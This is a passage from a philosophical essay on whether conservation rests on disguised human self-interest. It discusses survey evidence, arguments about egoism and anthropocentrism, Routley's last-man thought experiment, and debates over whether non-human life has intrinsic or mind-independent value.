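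The results do support a charge of favouritism towards whatever resembles us. A sceptic could call that an indirect kind of self-love, like the generosity of someone who helps only people from his own town. But his neighbours still get the help. (Whether the evolved origin of such feelings discredits them is a different question from whether they are selfish.)

The bias also doesn't seem fixed. Compassion scores varied with the volunteers' diet, their knowledge of biodiversity and their opinions about the worth of animal life, which suggests that judgement adjusts the first emotional response. Ragusa (2025) notes in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people often feel more compassion once they learn how intelligent octopuses are or how some fish care for their young. Miralles and colleagues warn that people outside Europe, such as hunter-gatherers or herders, might answer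 differently.

### What people say they value

Researchers can ask people whether nature matters for its own sake, but the question is hard to word. Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson, in *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom of or anathema to conservation* (2015), examined 42 statements that earlier surveys had used to measure this and concluded that most of them could lead researchers to misclassify people. Surveys counted agreement with "It makes me sad to see natural environments destroyed" as a sign of valuing nature for itself, but someone might be sad only because there are fewer places to camp. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a person who agrees that nature contributes to human pleasure and welfare may also think that it matters apart from that.

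Questions without this defect suggest that the belief is very common. In The Conversation's *Does nature have value beyond what it provides humans?*, the same researchers report that more than 82% of Ohio residents and 81% of a national sample accepted that wildlife has intrinsic value. Hunters and non-hunters gave similar answers. The figure was over 90% among Ohioans who strongly identified as conservationists.

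It is easy to agree with a statement in a survey, however, and the belief was a poor predictor of other attitudes. The Ohio survey, which represented more than 2,700 households, also asked what should happen to a bear that wandered near houses, raided a garbage can, or broke into homes and caused serious damage. People who believed in the intrinsic value of wildlife were only slightly more inclined to leave the bear alone in the first two cases, and in the third the difference was not significant.

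Vucetich and colleagues observe that people who believe a bear has intrinsic value can still accept killing one if they have a compelling reason, which may include a bear entering their kitchen. People who believe in the intrinsic value of human beings also disagree about war and prisons. This is a reply to a sceptic who concludes that the belief in wildlife's intrinsic value is mostly talk. The survey therefore does not show how much weight people give to wildlife when it competes with something else they want.

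An experiment by Yehle, Michaelsen and colleagues (2024), *Conservation for nature and wildlife's sake*, is a little more revealing because it compared the effects of different reasons. The researchers showed 1,604 Americans a short description of bills that fund either wildlife crossings over roads or the protection of connected wild land. One group then read that such bills reflect concern for the well-being of people and society, another read that they reflect concern for wildlife and ecosystems, and a third read neither statement. Everyone rated the idea of a similar bill in their own state from 1 to 7.

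| Reason given | Average support |
|---|---|
| None | 5.63 |
| Well-being of people and society | 5.58 |
| Well-being of wildlife and ecosystems | 5.81 |

The researchers had predicted that the human reason would raise support most, but it made no detectable difference, while the wildlife reason raised support slightly. This result would be surprising if people supported conservation only for their own benefit. But the participants came from an online panel and were mostly liberal. The human reason may also have had little to add, because every participant had already read that the crossings reduce road collisions or that protecting the land makes it more resilient against natural disasters.

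Sandbrook, Fisher, Holmes and colleagues (2019) surveyed 9,264 conservationists in 149 countries about their views for *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided*. According to the Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Conservationists share 'core aims' but clash over ways forward, study finds*, 61% thought economic arguments for conservation were risky, and 73% thought they might displace other motives. People whose real motive was human benefit would be unlikely to worry about that.

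Conservationists do not all lean the same way, though. The University of Leeds' *Conservationists share core aims, but major rifts remain* (2019) reports that men and North Americans tended to favour an approach associated with protecting nature for its own sake, while women and conservationists from Africa and South America leaned towards approaches that benefit local communities. The sample contained too many Europeans and North Americans, so it probably exaggerates how common the first approach is among conservationists worldwide.

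### Does wanting something make it self-interest?

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still argue that the donor must get something out of saving turtles she will never see, even if only the pleasure of knowing they exist, because otherwise she wouldn't pay.

This is an old argument for egoism, the view that people only ever act in their own interest. The egoist says that people act on their preferences, which always reflect their self-interest, so people always act from self-interest. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), Richard Routley, who had made the charge of chauvinism in 1973, and Val Routley, later known as Val Plumwood, present this argument in order to refute it.

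The problem with the second step is that "interest" can mean two things. If it means a person's advantage, the step is false, because people join resistance movements that are likely to get them killed. If it means anything a person cares about, the step is true, but then the conclusion is only that people act on what they care about, which nobody denied. The egoist's argument seems both true and shocking only because the meaning of "interest" changes partway through.

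In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler pointed out a further problem with the appeal to pleasure. The donor enjoys knowing that there are turtles in the sea because she already cares what happens to them. A person who didn't care would get no pleasure from the news. So the pleasure can't explain why she began to care, though it may well help to keep her caring.

Guilt is a slightly different case because it comes with a belief that one has done something wrong. Someone who feels guilty about the extinction of a bird thinks that people ought not to have wiped it out. She may be mistaken, but to show that, the sceptic has to argue that wiping out the bird was not wrong, rather than just point out that she feels guilty. Some donors, though, may want relief from guilt more than they want to put things right. If a pill that removed the guilt would satisfy them just as well, the sceptic is right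 that they are acting out of self-interest.

### Whose values, and values about what

The same argument returns on a larger scale, with humanity in place of the individual. Routley and Routley thought that it lay behind most claims that ethics has to be human-centred, although they had never seen anyone write out its premises. It goes like this:

- Values are fixed by how valuers rank things.
- How valuers rank things is fixed by the valuers' interests.
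- The valuers are human beings.
- So values are fixed by human interests.

The mistake is in the second premise, which repeats the egoist's step with a group in place of a person. Human beings can do the ranking without ranking things by what is good for human beings. The third premise is also open to objection, since some animals may be valuers and some human beings, such as newborn babies, are not. But Routley and Routley show that repairing it, for instance by talking of "persons" instead of human beings, makes no difference. The first premise needs tightening too, because a person can prefer what she thinks less valuable, as smokers do, but the Routleys don't think this matters much.

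The Routleys' examples are people who campaign against strip mining or whaling. If the campaigners lost, humanity would get more minerals and more whale meat, at least for now. No doubt many of the campaigners are thinking of future generations, but the Routleys answer that in many cases this is not their only reason. Insisting that it must be, because the campaigners wouldn't otherwise care, stretches the word "interests" again.

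Callicott reaches the same conclusion by asking what valuing is. He thinks "value" is first of all a verb. Valuing, like desiring, is always directed at something, and if there were nobody to do it, nothing would be valuable. But people usually value things other than their own states of mind. When the botanist values the beggar's-tick for its own sake, she is the source of the value and the plant is its object.

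People at a drug company may value the Madagascar periwinkle for the anti-cancer drug vincristine. Humans are the source of that value too, so knowing that a value comes from humans doesn't settle whether it is instrumental or intrinsic. Paul Taylor made the same observation in 1981, in a passage that Callicott quotes. Taylor wrote that humans must do the valuing, but the value they ascribe to animals and plants doesn't derive from human well-being.

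Environmental ethicists sometimes mark the difference with the words "anthropogenic," meaning that something comes from human beings, and "anthropocentric." The ethicist Benzoni explains that Callicott's kind of value is anthropogenic but not anthropocentric. The two are easy to confuse, partly because writers use "anthropocentrism" in many senses, several of which Mylius collects in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*. Someone who moves between these senses can start from the truism that human values are human and conclude that only human beings matter.

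Routley and Routley suspect that people accept this conclusion because they see only one alternative, a strange kind of value that exists independently of all valuers and that humans detect by a special sense. Given that choice, human interests look like the sensible option. But Callicott's botanist illustrates a third possibility, which involves nothing mysterious.

They add that defenders of human interests need this third possibility too. If other species are valuable only as means to human welfare, we can ask whether human welfare is also valuable only as a means. If it is, there must be some further end, and the same question applies to that end. If it isn't, then at least one thing is valuable for its own sake, so the idea can't be incoherent when applied to a species. The argument is good, but it proves only that valuing a species for itself makes sense, and a person could accept it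 and still value only people.

Rolston is unsatisfied for another reason: he thinks it is mistaken and arrogant to make human beings the source of all value. If he is right, Callicott has conceded too much. But the charge of disguised self-interest fails on either view, so conservationists can answer the sceptic without deciding between Callicott and Rolston.

### The club with one rule

Routley and Routley called strong human-centred ethics "human chauvinism" because they thought it resembled other kinds of prejudice in favour of one's own group. The name is unfair if there is a good reason for excluding other species from moral concern, so they looked for one.

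Some philosophers have tried to settle the matter by defining their terms, for example by saying that a thing's value is its capacity to benefit someone, where "someone" means a human being. The Routleys compare this to a club that defends its membership policy by citing its own rules. One could use the same method to define morality as concerning only white men.

Others appeal to a feature that makes human beings special. The Routleys say that such a feature would have to belong to all human beings, including infants, and to nothing else. It would also have to explain why anything without it is a mere tool for those who have it. They considered about thirty candidates, including using language, having a sense of shame, making jokes and knowing that one will die, and found that each failed at least one of these tests. Rationality, for example, excludes many people if it means proving theorems,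 and includes many animals if it means solving practical problems. They also ask why moral concern should depend on reasoning rather than on some other ability, such as mixing concrete.

A defender could object that the first test is too strict, because belonging to a kind might matter in itself, as belonging to a family does. That would justify some favouritism, but a mother who puts her own children first does not conclude that other people's children are there for her use. The Routleys doubt even a milder rule that always ranks a human above a non-human. They say that if a boat had one place left, this rule would oblige you to rescue Adolf Hitler and leave behind a wombat that had led a kindly life.

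Another argument builds self-interest into morality by treating moral rules as a contract that people enter because it benefits them. Animals and plants cannot sign such a contract. The Routleys reply that babies can't either, and nobody thinks it permissible to use them as tools. People also make agreements for the sake of things other than themselves, such as rivers and old buildings. The Routleys suggest that different obligations apply to different things. The duty to keep an agreement can be owed only to those able to take part in it, but the duty not to cause suffering covers anything that can suffer, and a smaller set of duties may concern trees and mountains.

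### Is human-centred conservation self-serving?

Even if the sceptic has not shown that all concern for other species is selfish, Rolston may be right about the concern that openly rests on human benefit. He compares it to the foreign policy of a nation that considers only its own interest, and writes that neither "seems fully moral".

Someone who gives up income so that future generations will have clean rivers and wild rice is generous by any ordinary standard. Rolston grants that such reasons are moral, since they concern benefit and harm to persons. He objects that humanity as a group treats every other species as a resource, something to study, or entertainment.

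The comparison with foreign policy assumes that other species, like foreigners, have claims of their own. National selfishness is wrong because it ignores the claims of foreigners. If there were only rocks abroad, a policy of pure national interest would be blameless. Likewise, human-centred conservation is self-serving in Rolston's sense only if it ignores some claim that other species have. Rolston gives reasons for believing that they have such claims, but the charge of selfishness can't be one of those reasons, and an anthropocentrist who rejects them need not accept the charge.

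To illustrate the complaint, Callicott imagines Abraham Lincoln trying to end slavery by telling plantation owners that hired labour was cheaper and that freeing their slaves would be a chance to improve their own values. This might have spared the country a war, but it would have left out what was wrong with slavery. Callicott sees nothing wrong with giving such reasons alongside the right one. He objects to Norton's convergence hypothesis because he thinks that even if the same policies serve both human interests and nature's, people should want the right reasons for them. Like Rolston's comparison, though, this one persuades only people who already think that species have a moral claim, as slaves did.

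Rolston has a better argument against people who think conservation is about human character. On their view, carelessly wiping out a species is like smashing a statue, which degrades the vandal but doesn't hurt the statue. Rolston asks why destroying something without value should degrade anyone. He also finds something unattractive in a person who protects the beggar's-tick to be the kind of person who protects it, and character seems to improve when people pay attention to something other than themselves.

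This argument doesn't fully defeat the appeal to character, because someone who destroys things without trying to find out what they are has a fault even if the things turn out to be worthless. But the argument does show that a conservationist who cares mainly about her own virtue is focused on the wrong thing, and "self-serving" seems a fair description of her.

### Bernard Williams on human concern

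In *Must a Concern for the Environment be Centred on Human Beings?* (1992), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argues that human beings are the ones asking how to treat the environment, and they can only decide from a human standpoint. The answers therefore have to be in terms of values that human beings can understand and build into their lives. But it doesn't follow, he argues, that the answers must favour human beings or be about their welfare.

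Up to this point Williams agreed with Callicott and the Routleys, but he was less confident than they were that concern for species or wilderness is simply concern for animals carried further. Sympathy with a suffering animal is a fairly direct extension of sympathy with a suffering person. Species and mountain ranges don't suffer, so he looked for another attitude that might explain why people hold back from destroying them.

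He found it in what he called Promethean fear, after the figure in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods. It is a fear of taking our relations with nature too lightly, rather than a fear for our safety. A person who feels it may hesitate to dam a country's last wild river even when engineers have shown that the dam is safe. Williams also noticed that preserving wild places is awkward, because people now have so much power over nature that a wild place survives only if they decide to keep it. They must use their power to preserve something that matters partly because it is beyond their power.

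The attitude Williams describes is a concern about human conduct that does not aim at human advantage. A sceptic might say that it is still about us, because it concerns how human beings stand towards the rest of the world. But awe at a mountain is also partly a sense of being small, and people who feel it don't conclude that the mountain serves their interests. Neither the sceptic's account nor Rolston's has an obvious place for this kind of concern. It is also a rather uncertain guide, since it would give us a strong reason not to drain a great marsh but only a weak reason to save one weed that grows on old piers.

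### The human timescale

The philosopher William Grey made a subtler case for human-centred ethics in *Anthropocentrism and Deep Ecology* (1993). He asked what environmentalists mean when they talk about what is good for the planet, without claiming that people are selfish or can value only their own welfare.

Over hundreds of millions of years, the planet has been through several mass extinctions. Each destroyed a large share of the species then alive, and each time the survivors spread and diversified, typically over millions of years, until there was as much life as before, or more. On that timescale, a wave of extinctions caused by humans is one more episode, and it may open the way for new kinds of creature, as the end of the large dinosaurs did for mammals. Many different sets of species could make a flourishing planet, and most of them don't include humans. So if people leave aside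 all human interests and preferences, they can't say that the present set of species is better than whatever would replace it.

Grey gives the example of an asteroid on course for the Earth. A collision would be natural and would create opportunities for small, adaptable organisms, yet hardly anyone thinks that people should let it happen. He concludes that people who call a change bad for the planet are already judging it on a human timescale and favouring a world that suits creatures like us. He doesn't think this justifies greed, because a sensible view of human interests includes a rich and varied living world.

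This is a serious objection to the phrase "good for the planet," which is often used carelessly. Anyone who means it literally should say over what period, and why that period. But two things limit how far the objection supports Grey's argument.

His reasoning applies equally to human beings. Over a hundred million years, the death of everyone in a city makes no difference either, and other people or animals will fill the space. But nobody concludes that their deaths are bad only on a conveniently chosen timescale. We judge the harm by the lives of those who were harmed. Likewise, the pain of a mouse in a trap lasts minutes, and it is no less bad for the mouse because life on Earth has lasted billions of years.

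It also matters which timescale people choose and why. A human lifetime is a poor measure for a species, which commonly lasts a million years or more. Someone who cares about the beggar's-tick has to think about a lineage that existed before any botanist and could outlast them all, so they choose a period that suits the plant. The fact that a human chose the period doesn't show that the person's concern is about humans, and the same inference failed in the argument about interests.

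Attfield, who answered Sober on ignorance, rejects human-centred ethics of Grey's kind. He takes "intrinsic value" to mean that there are reasons to promote or protect something because of what it is, whether or not anyone cares about it. The flourishing of a living creature provides such reasons, and what counts as flourishing depends on the creature. A mayfly flourishes for a day and an oak for centuries, and human interests determine neither period.

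If that is right, Grey's problem of too many possible planets largely goes away for anyone concerned with creatures that exist now, because these have a good that people can help or harm, whatever evolution might produce later. The problem is harder for people who value species or the variety of life as such, because they have to explain why today's species matter more than their successors. Attfield's account also depends on the claim that a creature's flourishing gives reasons to everyone, including people who are indifferent to it. Biology alone cannot establish that claim.

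## Can there be evidence that non-human life has value in itself?

Philosophers who think, as Attfield does, that non-human lives matter whether or not anyone cares about them usually support the claim with considered intuitions. These are judgements about cases that a person still holds after thinking them over, such as that it would be wrong to torture a stranger for fun. To test whether non-human life matters for its own sake, a philosopher can imagine a case where no human interest is at stake and ask whether destroying that life still seems wrong.

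### The last person on Earth

Richard Routley presented the most famous case of this kind to a philosophy congress in Bulgaria in 1973. A man who has outlived everyone else sets about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant". He can do it painlessly. Nobody else is left to need or miss the forests, and nobody will be born later, so the usual human-centred objections to destroying nature don't apply. Many people who consider the case still agree with Routley that the man acts wrongly.

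Routley was attacking a principle he thought central to Western ethics, that people may do what they like as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Lamb (2018) puts the attack as a short argument in *The Last Man*, a study of the example's history and logic. If the principle is right, the last man may kill everything. But he may not, so the principle is wrong. The argument is valid, so anyone who keeps the principle has to accept that the last man does nothing wrong.

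Lamb also points out that someone can reject the principle without believing that trees have rights or that living things have intrinsic value, a term Routley did not use in the 1973 paper. Routley even considered a revision that stays close to human interests by forbidding actions that would harm other people if there were any around. The last man would then act wrongly by destroying a forest that a visitor could have enjoyed, although no visitor will ever come.

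Richard and Val Routley later called this idea a disguised belief in intrinsic value. Lamb disagrees, because the last man might have to save much less for imaginary visitors than he would if he were saving things for their own sake. This seems right, since imaginary visitors would want a forest but would hardly notice whether the beggar's-tick was growing on its mudflat.

By 1980 the Routleys had concluded that the last man's act is wrong because he destroys things with intrinsic value. Peterson and Sandin (2013), in *The last man argument revisited*, worked out what someone has to assume to reach that conclusion. Their version, as Kaarlaakso (2025) reports in *Vain yksi heistä selviytyi*, a Finnish thesis on the case, runs roughly as follows:

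1. It is wrong for the last man to destroy nature deliberately.
2. Nothing else explains why it is wrong.
3. If it is wrong to destroy something deliberately, and nothing else explains why, then that thing has value that is not instrumental.
4. So something in nature has value that is not instrumental.

Peterson and Sandin accept the third step, which links wrongness to value, but think the Routleys were too quick to assume that nothing else could explain the wrongness.

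### Is something else wrong with what he does?

An obvious alternative is harm to animals. The last man causes no pain, but he kills animals that would otherwise have gone on living, perhaps pleasantly. A sentientist who thinks death is bad for animals can therefore condemn him without attributing value to plants or species. The Routleys noted that they would need a version without sentient creatures to answer defenders of animals.

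Kaarlaakso describes a 1981 thought experiment of Attfield's in which a nuclear war has killed every sentient being except one man, who has minutes to live. He can cut down the last elm, which would otherwise propagate its species, although no sentient life would ever evolve from it. Attfield thought cutting it down would still be wrong. Mary Anne Warren imagined a virus that is about to kill every animal on Earth, and a second that would kill all the plants, but only after the last animal had died. Nobody would ever know that someone had released the second virus. She asked why anyone should then refrain from releasing it.

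These cases remove the harm to animals, but for many people they probably also remove some of the horror, which suggests that this harm caused part of the original reaction. Attfield's elm is also ambiguous, since it is both a living thing and the last of its kind. A biocentrist and an ecocentrist could agree that he shouldn't cut it down but disagree about why.

Another explanation is that people may be reacting to the last man's bad character, since he seems to be killing for the sake of it, and not to the loss of what he kills. Peterson and Sandin point out that Routley said nothing about the man's character or motives, which matter a great deal in virtue ethics, the approach that judges conduct by the character it expresses. Altshuler also looks for an explanation in features of human agents instead of in nature. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021) objects to a similar reply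 by followers of Kant. It compares them to someone who thinks bullying is wrong because it makes the bully a bad person, and forgets about the victim. The comparison works if plants and species can be victims, but the last-person case was supposed to establish that.

Routley's second example deals with motive. Instead of one man, there is a large population who know that radiation has made them all infertile. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, empty the seas of fish and turn the forests into plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep busy and avoid dwelling on their coming extinction. (Callicott, retelling the story in 1979, had the people act out of bitterness, but Lamb notes that Routley had deliberately avoided this.) Routley thought they too behaved badly.

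Peterson and Sandin think that people's sense of wrongness weakens when the destroyer has more acceptable motives. That is some evidence for the explanation from character. But the last people also benefit from the destruction, while the last man gains little or nothing. Someone who believed that forests had intrinsic value would also expect the last people's conduct to seem less bad, because it benefits humans. We therefore can't determine from the weaker reaction which explanation is right.

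A better test is to remove the destroyer. G. E. Moore did this in 1903, when he asked his readers to imagine two worlds, one as beautiful as they could make it and the other a heap of filth, and to suppose that no human being could ever see either of them. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. He called this the method of isolation, which tests whether a thing has intrinsic value by considering whether it would be good if it existed entirely alone. Nobody in Moore's example has motives, so the explanation from character can't apply.

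But Moore later changed his mind. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that a good state of affairs must include somebody having an experience. Since the inventor of the test changed his verdict, other people should not be very confident in theirs.

### Human ideals without humans

People may also be judging the last man by ideals that make sense in ordinary life, where destroying a forest nearly always harms somebody, even though the usual reasons for those ideals no longer exist in his case.

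In 1974 the philosopher Stanley Benn, who otherwise defended a human-centred ethic, imagined that all human beings were going to die next Christmas Day. He thought that anyone who cared about art would find it a further cause for regret if some great works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction. But anyone who does, and who feels the same about the forests, has some reason to think that the feeling isn't about life in particular. It may be a general dislike of seeing fine things destroyed, learned from living among things that other people made and enjoyed.

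Human wishes can also outlast the people who have them. Robert Elliot, another Australian philosopher, observed that some utilitarians count the fulfilment of a wish as good even if the person never learns of it. On this view, if Richard Routley wanted in 1978 for stands of mountain ash to be growing in 2078, that was a reason for them to be there, and the last man does wrong by frustrating the wishes of the dead. Routley would have thought this the wrong sort of reason. He wrote that the blue whale's survival should not depend on what people know about or see on television. But the last man case was meant to show that something other than human wishes matters, and a reader's reaction to it can't show this if the wishes of the dead explain that reaction equally well.

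Peterson and Sandin doubt more generally whether people's reactions are consistent. They think the last man's act seems less wrong if nature was going to perish soon anyway, or if the living things he destroys are on a distant planet much like Earth. If nature has intrinsic value, they argue, neither difference should matter. Their point about time isn't persuasive, because someone who destroys a forest that would have lasted a thousand years plausibly destroys more value than someone who destroys one with a week left. Distance is a better example, since being far away doesn't make a forest less valuable. But people also tend to feel less about strangers who suffer far away, and few would conclude that those strangers matter less.

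Kaarlaakso adds two doubts about Peterson and Sandin's criticism. In some of their cases the man has to act to save nature, whereas in Routley's he only has to leave it alone, which might account for some of the difference. The criticism also assumes that other people share the reactions they describe, which someone would need to check.

Even a very thorough survey would not answer an objection that Don Mannison, an early critic of the Routleys, raised in the 1970s. He said the Routleys had to show that one response is right, not that people tend to give it. Lamb thinks the example can at least reveal to people that they already value parts of nature for their own sake. That is a fact about people, and it supports the claim that nature has value in itself only if their reactions are some guide to what is valuable.

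### Rolston's mind-independent value

The case also doesn't settle whether value requires a valuer. According to *The Modal Last Man* (2011), an account of a talk by Lamb, Routley thought that a thing could have value with no actual valuer, which still allows that value requires a possible one. Rolston makes a stronger claim. As Svoboda explains in *Why there is no Evidence for the Intrinsic Value of Non-humans* (2011), Rolston treats the value of natural things as a property they have independently of what any actual or possible valuer believes, wants or feels.

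McShane (2007), in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, compares intrinsic value, as Rolston understands it, to the property of being made of carbon. A plant was made of carbon before there were chemists, and it would still be made of carbon if it were the only thing in the universe. Rolston thinks the same is true of its value. He also regards this value as a natural property, whereas Moore thought goodness was not one.

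Callicott objected that this fits badly with modern science. Scientists explain the greenness of a tree by the light it reflects and by what happens in the eye and mind of someone looking at it. Callicott found it hard to believe that the tree's greenness depends on an observer when its value doesn't. This objection is strongest if value is like colour. Rolston could reply that value is more like health, since a tree can be diseased whether or not anyone looks at it. But he would then have to explain why a healthy tree is valuable, which raises the problem of getting from "is" to "ought" again.

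Norton asked how people could find out about a property that exists independently of all human experience. McShane answers that water existed before anyone had a concept of it, yet people learned about it through experience. So a property's independence from minds doesn't prevent people from learning about it. But people can say which experiences are evidence of water, and Norton was right that Rolston needed to say which experiences are evidence of value.

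Green (1996) argues in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness* that most environmental value can't be a property that things have in isolation. When Cape Barren geese were in danger of extinction in the 1970s, it was very important to protect every breeding pair. About twenty years later there were so many geese that they were sometimes a nuisance, and any one pair mattered much less, even though it might be just like a pair from the 1970s. This shows that the importance of protecting something depends on circumstances, but Rolston can accept that, since a doctor can treat the sickest patient first without thinking that patient is worth more than the others.

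### Two worlds that look the same

Svoboda thinks that Norton's question has no answer. He asks us to imagine two natural worlds, A and B, that are alike except that some non-human things in A have mind-independent value and none in B do. An investigator named Hubert observes both worlds as carefully as he likes. The beggar's-tick in A flowers, sets seed and dies exactly as it does in B. If Hubert infers from any of its features that the plant in A has mind-independent value, he should infer the same about the plant in B, which has no such value.

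According to Svoboda, people in the actual world are in Hubert's position, except that they can't even visit the other world to compare. His argument has six steps:

1. People are justified in believing that some non-human things have mind-independent value only if they have evidence for it.
2. The evidence would have to come from a faculty of intuition, or from an inference based on the things' observable properties.
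3. It can't come from intuition, because human beings have no such faculty.
4. It can't come from observable properties, because those could just as well exist in a world without mind-independent value.
5. So people have no evidence that any non-human thing has mind-independent value.
6. So they are not justified in believing that any does.

Svoboda allows that some living things may have value in themselves, but he thinks that nobody could ever be justified in believing that they do.

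As it stands, the fourth step sets too high a standard for evidence. A world that contains dinosaur bones but never contained any dinosaurs is also conceivable, but the bones are still excellent evidence of dinosaurs. Evidence for a claim only has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and doesn't have to rule out every conceivable alternative.

Svoboda's argument can be restated to meet this objection. Let E be everything that anyone could observe about the beggar's-tick, and let V be the claim that the plant has mind-independent value. If the value makes no difference to how the plant grows or looks, then

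P(E | V) = P(E | not V).

The argument is much stronger when put in terms of likelihood. The observations are equally likely whether or not the plant has value in itself, so they are not evidence either way. Dinosaur bones are evidence of dinosaurs because we would be very unlikely to find them if dinosaurs had never existed.

Svoboda uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman to make a similar point. Someone sees two children set a cat on fire and judges that it is wrong. She sees the children, the fire and the cat writhing, but not a further property of wrongness. Harman thought that her psychology was enough to explain her judgement. If the value of living things doesn't help to explain why people believe in it, their belief is not evidence that it exists.

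### Could world B exist?

Defenders of mind-independent value can reply that a world like B is impossible. Moore held that a good thing's goodness follows from its natural properties, although goodness is not identical to any of them. Two things with the same natural properties must then be equally good. On this view, anyone who thinks that the plant in A has value and the plant in B lacks it is mistaken, even though the description contains no contradiction.

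Svoboda answers that he means logical possibility, and that the two worlds are logically possible because anyone can conceive of them without contradiction. This is not a good answer. People can conceive of water that contains no hydrogen, and before modern chemistry nobody would have seen anything wrong with the idea, but there could be no such water. Similarly, it is hard to believe that if two mice were alike in every way, in exactly the same pain and the same circumstances, the pain of only one could be bad. Most moral philosophers think there can't be a difference in value without some other difference. If they are right, at most one of Svoboda's worlds is possible.

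But this reply doesn't provide any evidence of value. Suppose a biocentrist thinks value follows necessarily from being alive, and a sentientist thinks it follows necessarily from being able to feel. They agree about every observable fact concerning the beggar's-tick, yet each thinks the other's view could not possibly be true. They can't settle their disagreement by experiment, as chemists could settle what water is. They need another way to find out which natural features carry value, and the obvious one is to think about cases like Attfield's elm.

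### Is intuition evidence?

Svoboda writes that someone who appeals to intuition would have to show that humans have a faculty of intuition, that it can detect mind-independent value, and that it is reliable. He thinks this would be difficult and that few philosophers would want to try.

If intuition is a special sense that perceives value as eyes perceive light, Svoboda is surely right. But a considered intuition may simply be a judgement that seems true on reflection, and people rely on such judgements in subjects other than ethics. Svoboda's own argument starts from one, the claim that people are justified in believing something only if they have evidence for it. No one could establish that claim by observation, since a world in which it was false could look exactly like ours. A reader accepts it because it seems right when she thinks about it. If that is a good enough reason, she can't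 dismiss every moral judgement simply because it has the same kind of support.

This argument defends intuition in general, but some intuitions are much better than others. Nearly everyone agrees about the burning cat, but Moore changed his mind about the beautiful world, and Mannison was not convinced that the last man does wrong. Richard Routley, who later took the name Richard Sylvan, addressed this problem by comparing valuing with perception. According to Lamb, he thought people apprehend value through emotion as they apprehend shapes through sensation, and that emotions, like sensations, need checking. A reaction deserves less trust if it comes from drink or temporary excitement, or if the person learned it from her culture. Sylvan's example was someone terrified of harmless spiders but not sickened by a massacre of dolphins. Reactions that stay the same over time and after reflection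 deserve more trust.

These are sensible checks, but they mostly test whether a reaction is stable, and people can hold a prejudice all their lives. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that the evolution of our moral feelings gives a further reason for doubt. So the last-person case is weak evidence that other living things are valuable for their own sake, and no evidence that their value is mind-independent in Rolston's sense. People would be appalled by the last man even if forests had intrinsic value only because people value them for their own sake.

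### What about the value of human beings?

Svoboda limits his conclusion to non-human things, but the argument applies equally to people. Suppose that Hubert visits two worlds full of people. In both worlds the people make plans, fall in love and grieve for their dead, but only in one of them do they have mind-independent value. Hubert can't tell which world is which. People value themselves and one another in both worlds, so that doesn't help him. If the argument shows that nobody has evidence that the beggar's-tick has mind-independent value, it also shows that nobody has evidence that his own children do.

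An anthropocentrist who wants to use Svoboda's argument against Rolston therefore needs separate proof that human beings have value. Green doubts that this is any easier to find. Kant based the special worth of people on their capacity for a good will, guided by moral principles that reason can grasp without experience. Green argues that this basis is gone if human beings are simply evolved creatures pursuing their own good. A person's survival doesn't have worth just because she values it. A very wicked person also has a good of his own, and it may be bad if he achieves it.

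One could accept the result and conclude that nothing has mind-independent value. Many philosophers think this, but they don't generally conclude that killing people is permissible. They explain the wrongness of murder in some other way, for instance by what people care about, or by principles that no one could reasonably reject. So the lack of mind-independent value can't show that wiping out a species is permissible either. The anthropocentrist still has to show that the other explanation covers people and leaves out everything else.

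A person in severe pain doesn't need to infer that the pain is bad. This seems to be a kind of evidence that Hubert's observations leave out. Someone might argue that human value is special because each person knows it from the inside, but this evidence supports the importance of feeling, which humans share with mice and, as far as anyone knows, not with weeds.

### Value that people confer

Svoboda explicitly sets aside other kinds of intrinsic value, including the kind Callicott defends, which people confer by valuing a thing for its own sake. Evidence for this kind is easy to find, because one only has to ask whether anybody values the beggar's-tick in that way.

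This theory can even accommodate the last man. Elliot argued that the valuing can happen at a different time, so if people today value the forests that will outlive them, those forests will have value when everyone is dead. If things had value only while someone was valuing them, nothing would have value after the last man's death, and it would make no difference whether he left behind a forest or a desert.

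The theory has difficulty with people who care about different things, or about nothing. Lamb observes that if one person values a marsh for its own sake and another detests it, the theory seems to imply either that the marsh is both valuable and vile, or that it is valuable for one person and vile for the other. Green develops the objection by comparing value to colour. Tomatoes are red because they look red to most people, and a colour-blind person who can't see the red is mistaken by that standard. If value worked the same way, the majority would decide what is valuable. If most people saw a ditch full of leeches and a few saw a precious wild river, the few would be wrong. Elliot's solution doesn't help the few, since most people in the past and the future may not care about wild rivers either.

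Green thinks this makes a practical difference. When people disagree about what is funny, they see no need to decide who is correct and are happy to let the market supply comedy, but they don't leave it to the market to decide what is poisonous. If the value of species were like the funniness of jokes, she argues, governments would have little justification for protecting them. She overstates this a little, because governments protect old buildings that many citizens value, without first proving that those who find them ugly are wrong. But protection on that basis would last only as long as enough people cared.

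An example that Green takes from Leopold shows the same thing happening with the value of human beings. When Ulysses came home from his travels, he hanged a number of slave girls, which was acceptable at the time. Most people today would say he was wrong to treat their lives so lightly. They mean more than that the girls have value from a modern point of view and had none from his. Anyone who thinks all value is conferred has to find a way to express this further claim, for people as well as for rivers.

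Green proposes that most value in nature is objective but depends on relations between things. A wetland is good for the birds that live in it, whatever people think of either. This is true, but it leaves open whether the birds' well-being matters. Green admits that on a purely naturalistic view all ethical value is "in danger of being bleached away", because each creature simply pursues its own ends. She suggests that the biosphere as a whole might have intrinsic value, which would give value to whatever contributes to it. Svoboda could then describe two worlds that differ only in the value of their biospheres.

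### McShane and reasons to care

McShane thinks much of the trouble comes from using "intrinsic value" to mean several things. Some philosophers mean that a thing has a special role in moral decisions, such as having moral standing. Others mean that it is valuable because of its internal properties. Still others, like Rolston, mean that its value would exist even if there were no one to value it. McShane prefers a fourth meaning, on which claims about a thing's intrinsic value are claims about how it makes sense to care about it. On this view, the beggar's-tick has intrinsic value if it deserves to be cared about in its own right.

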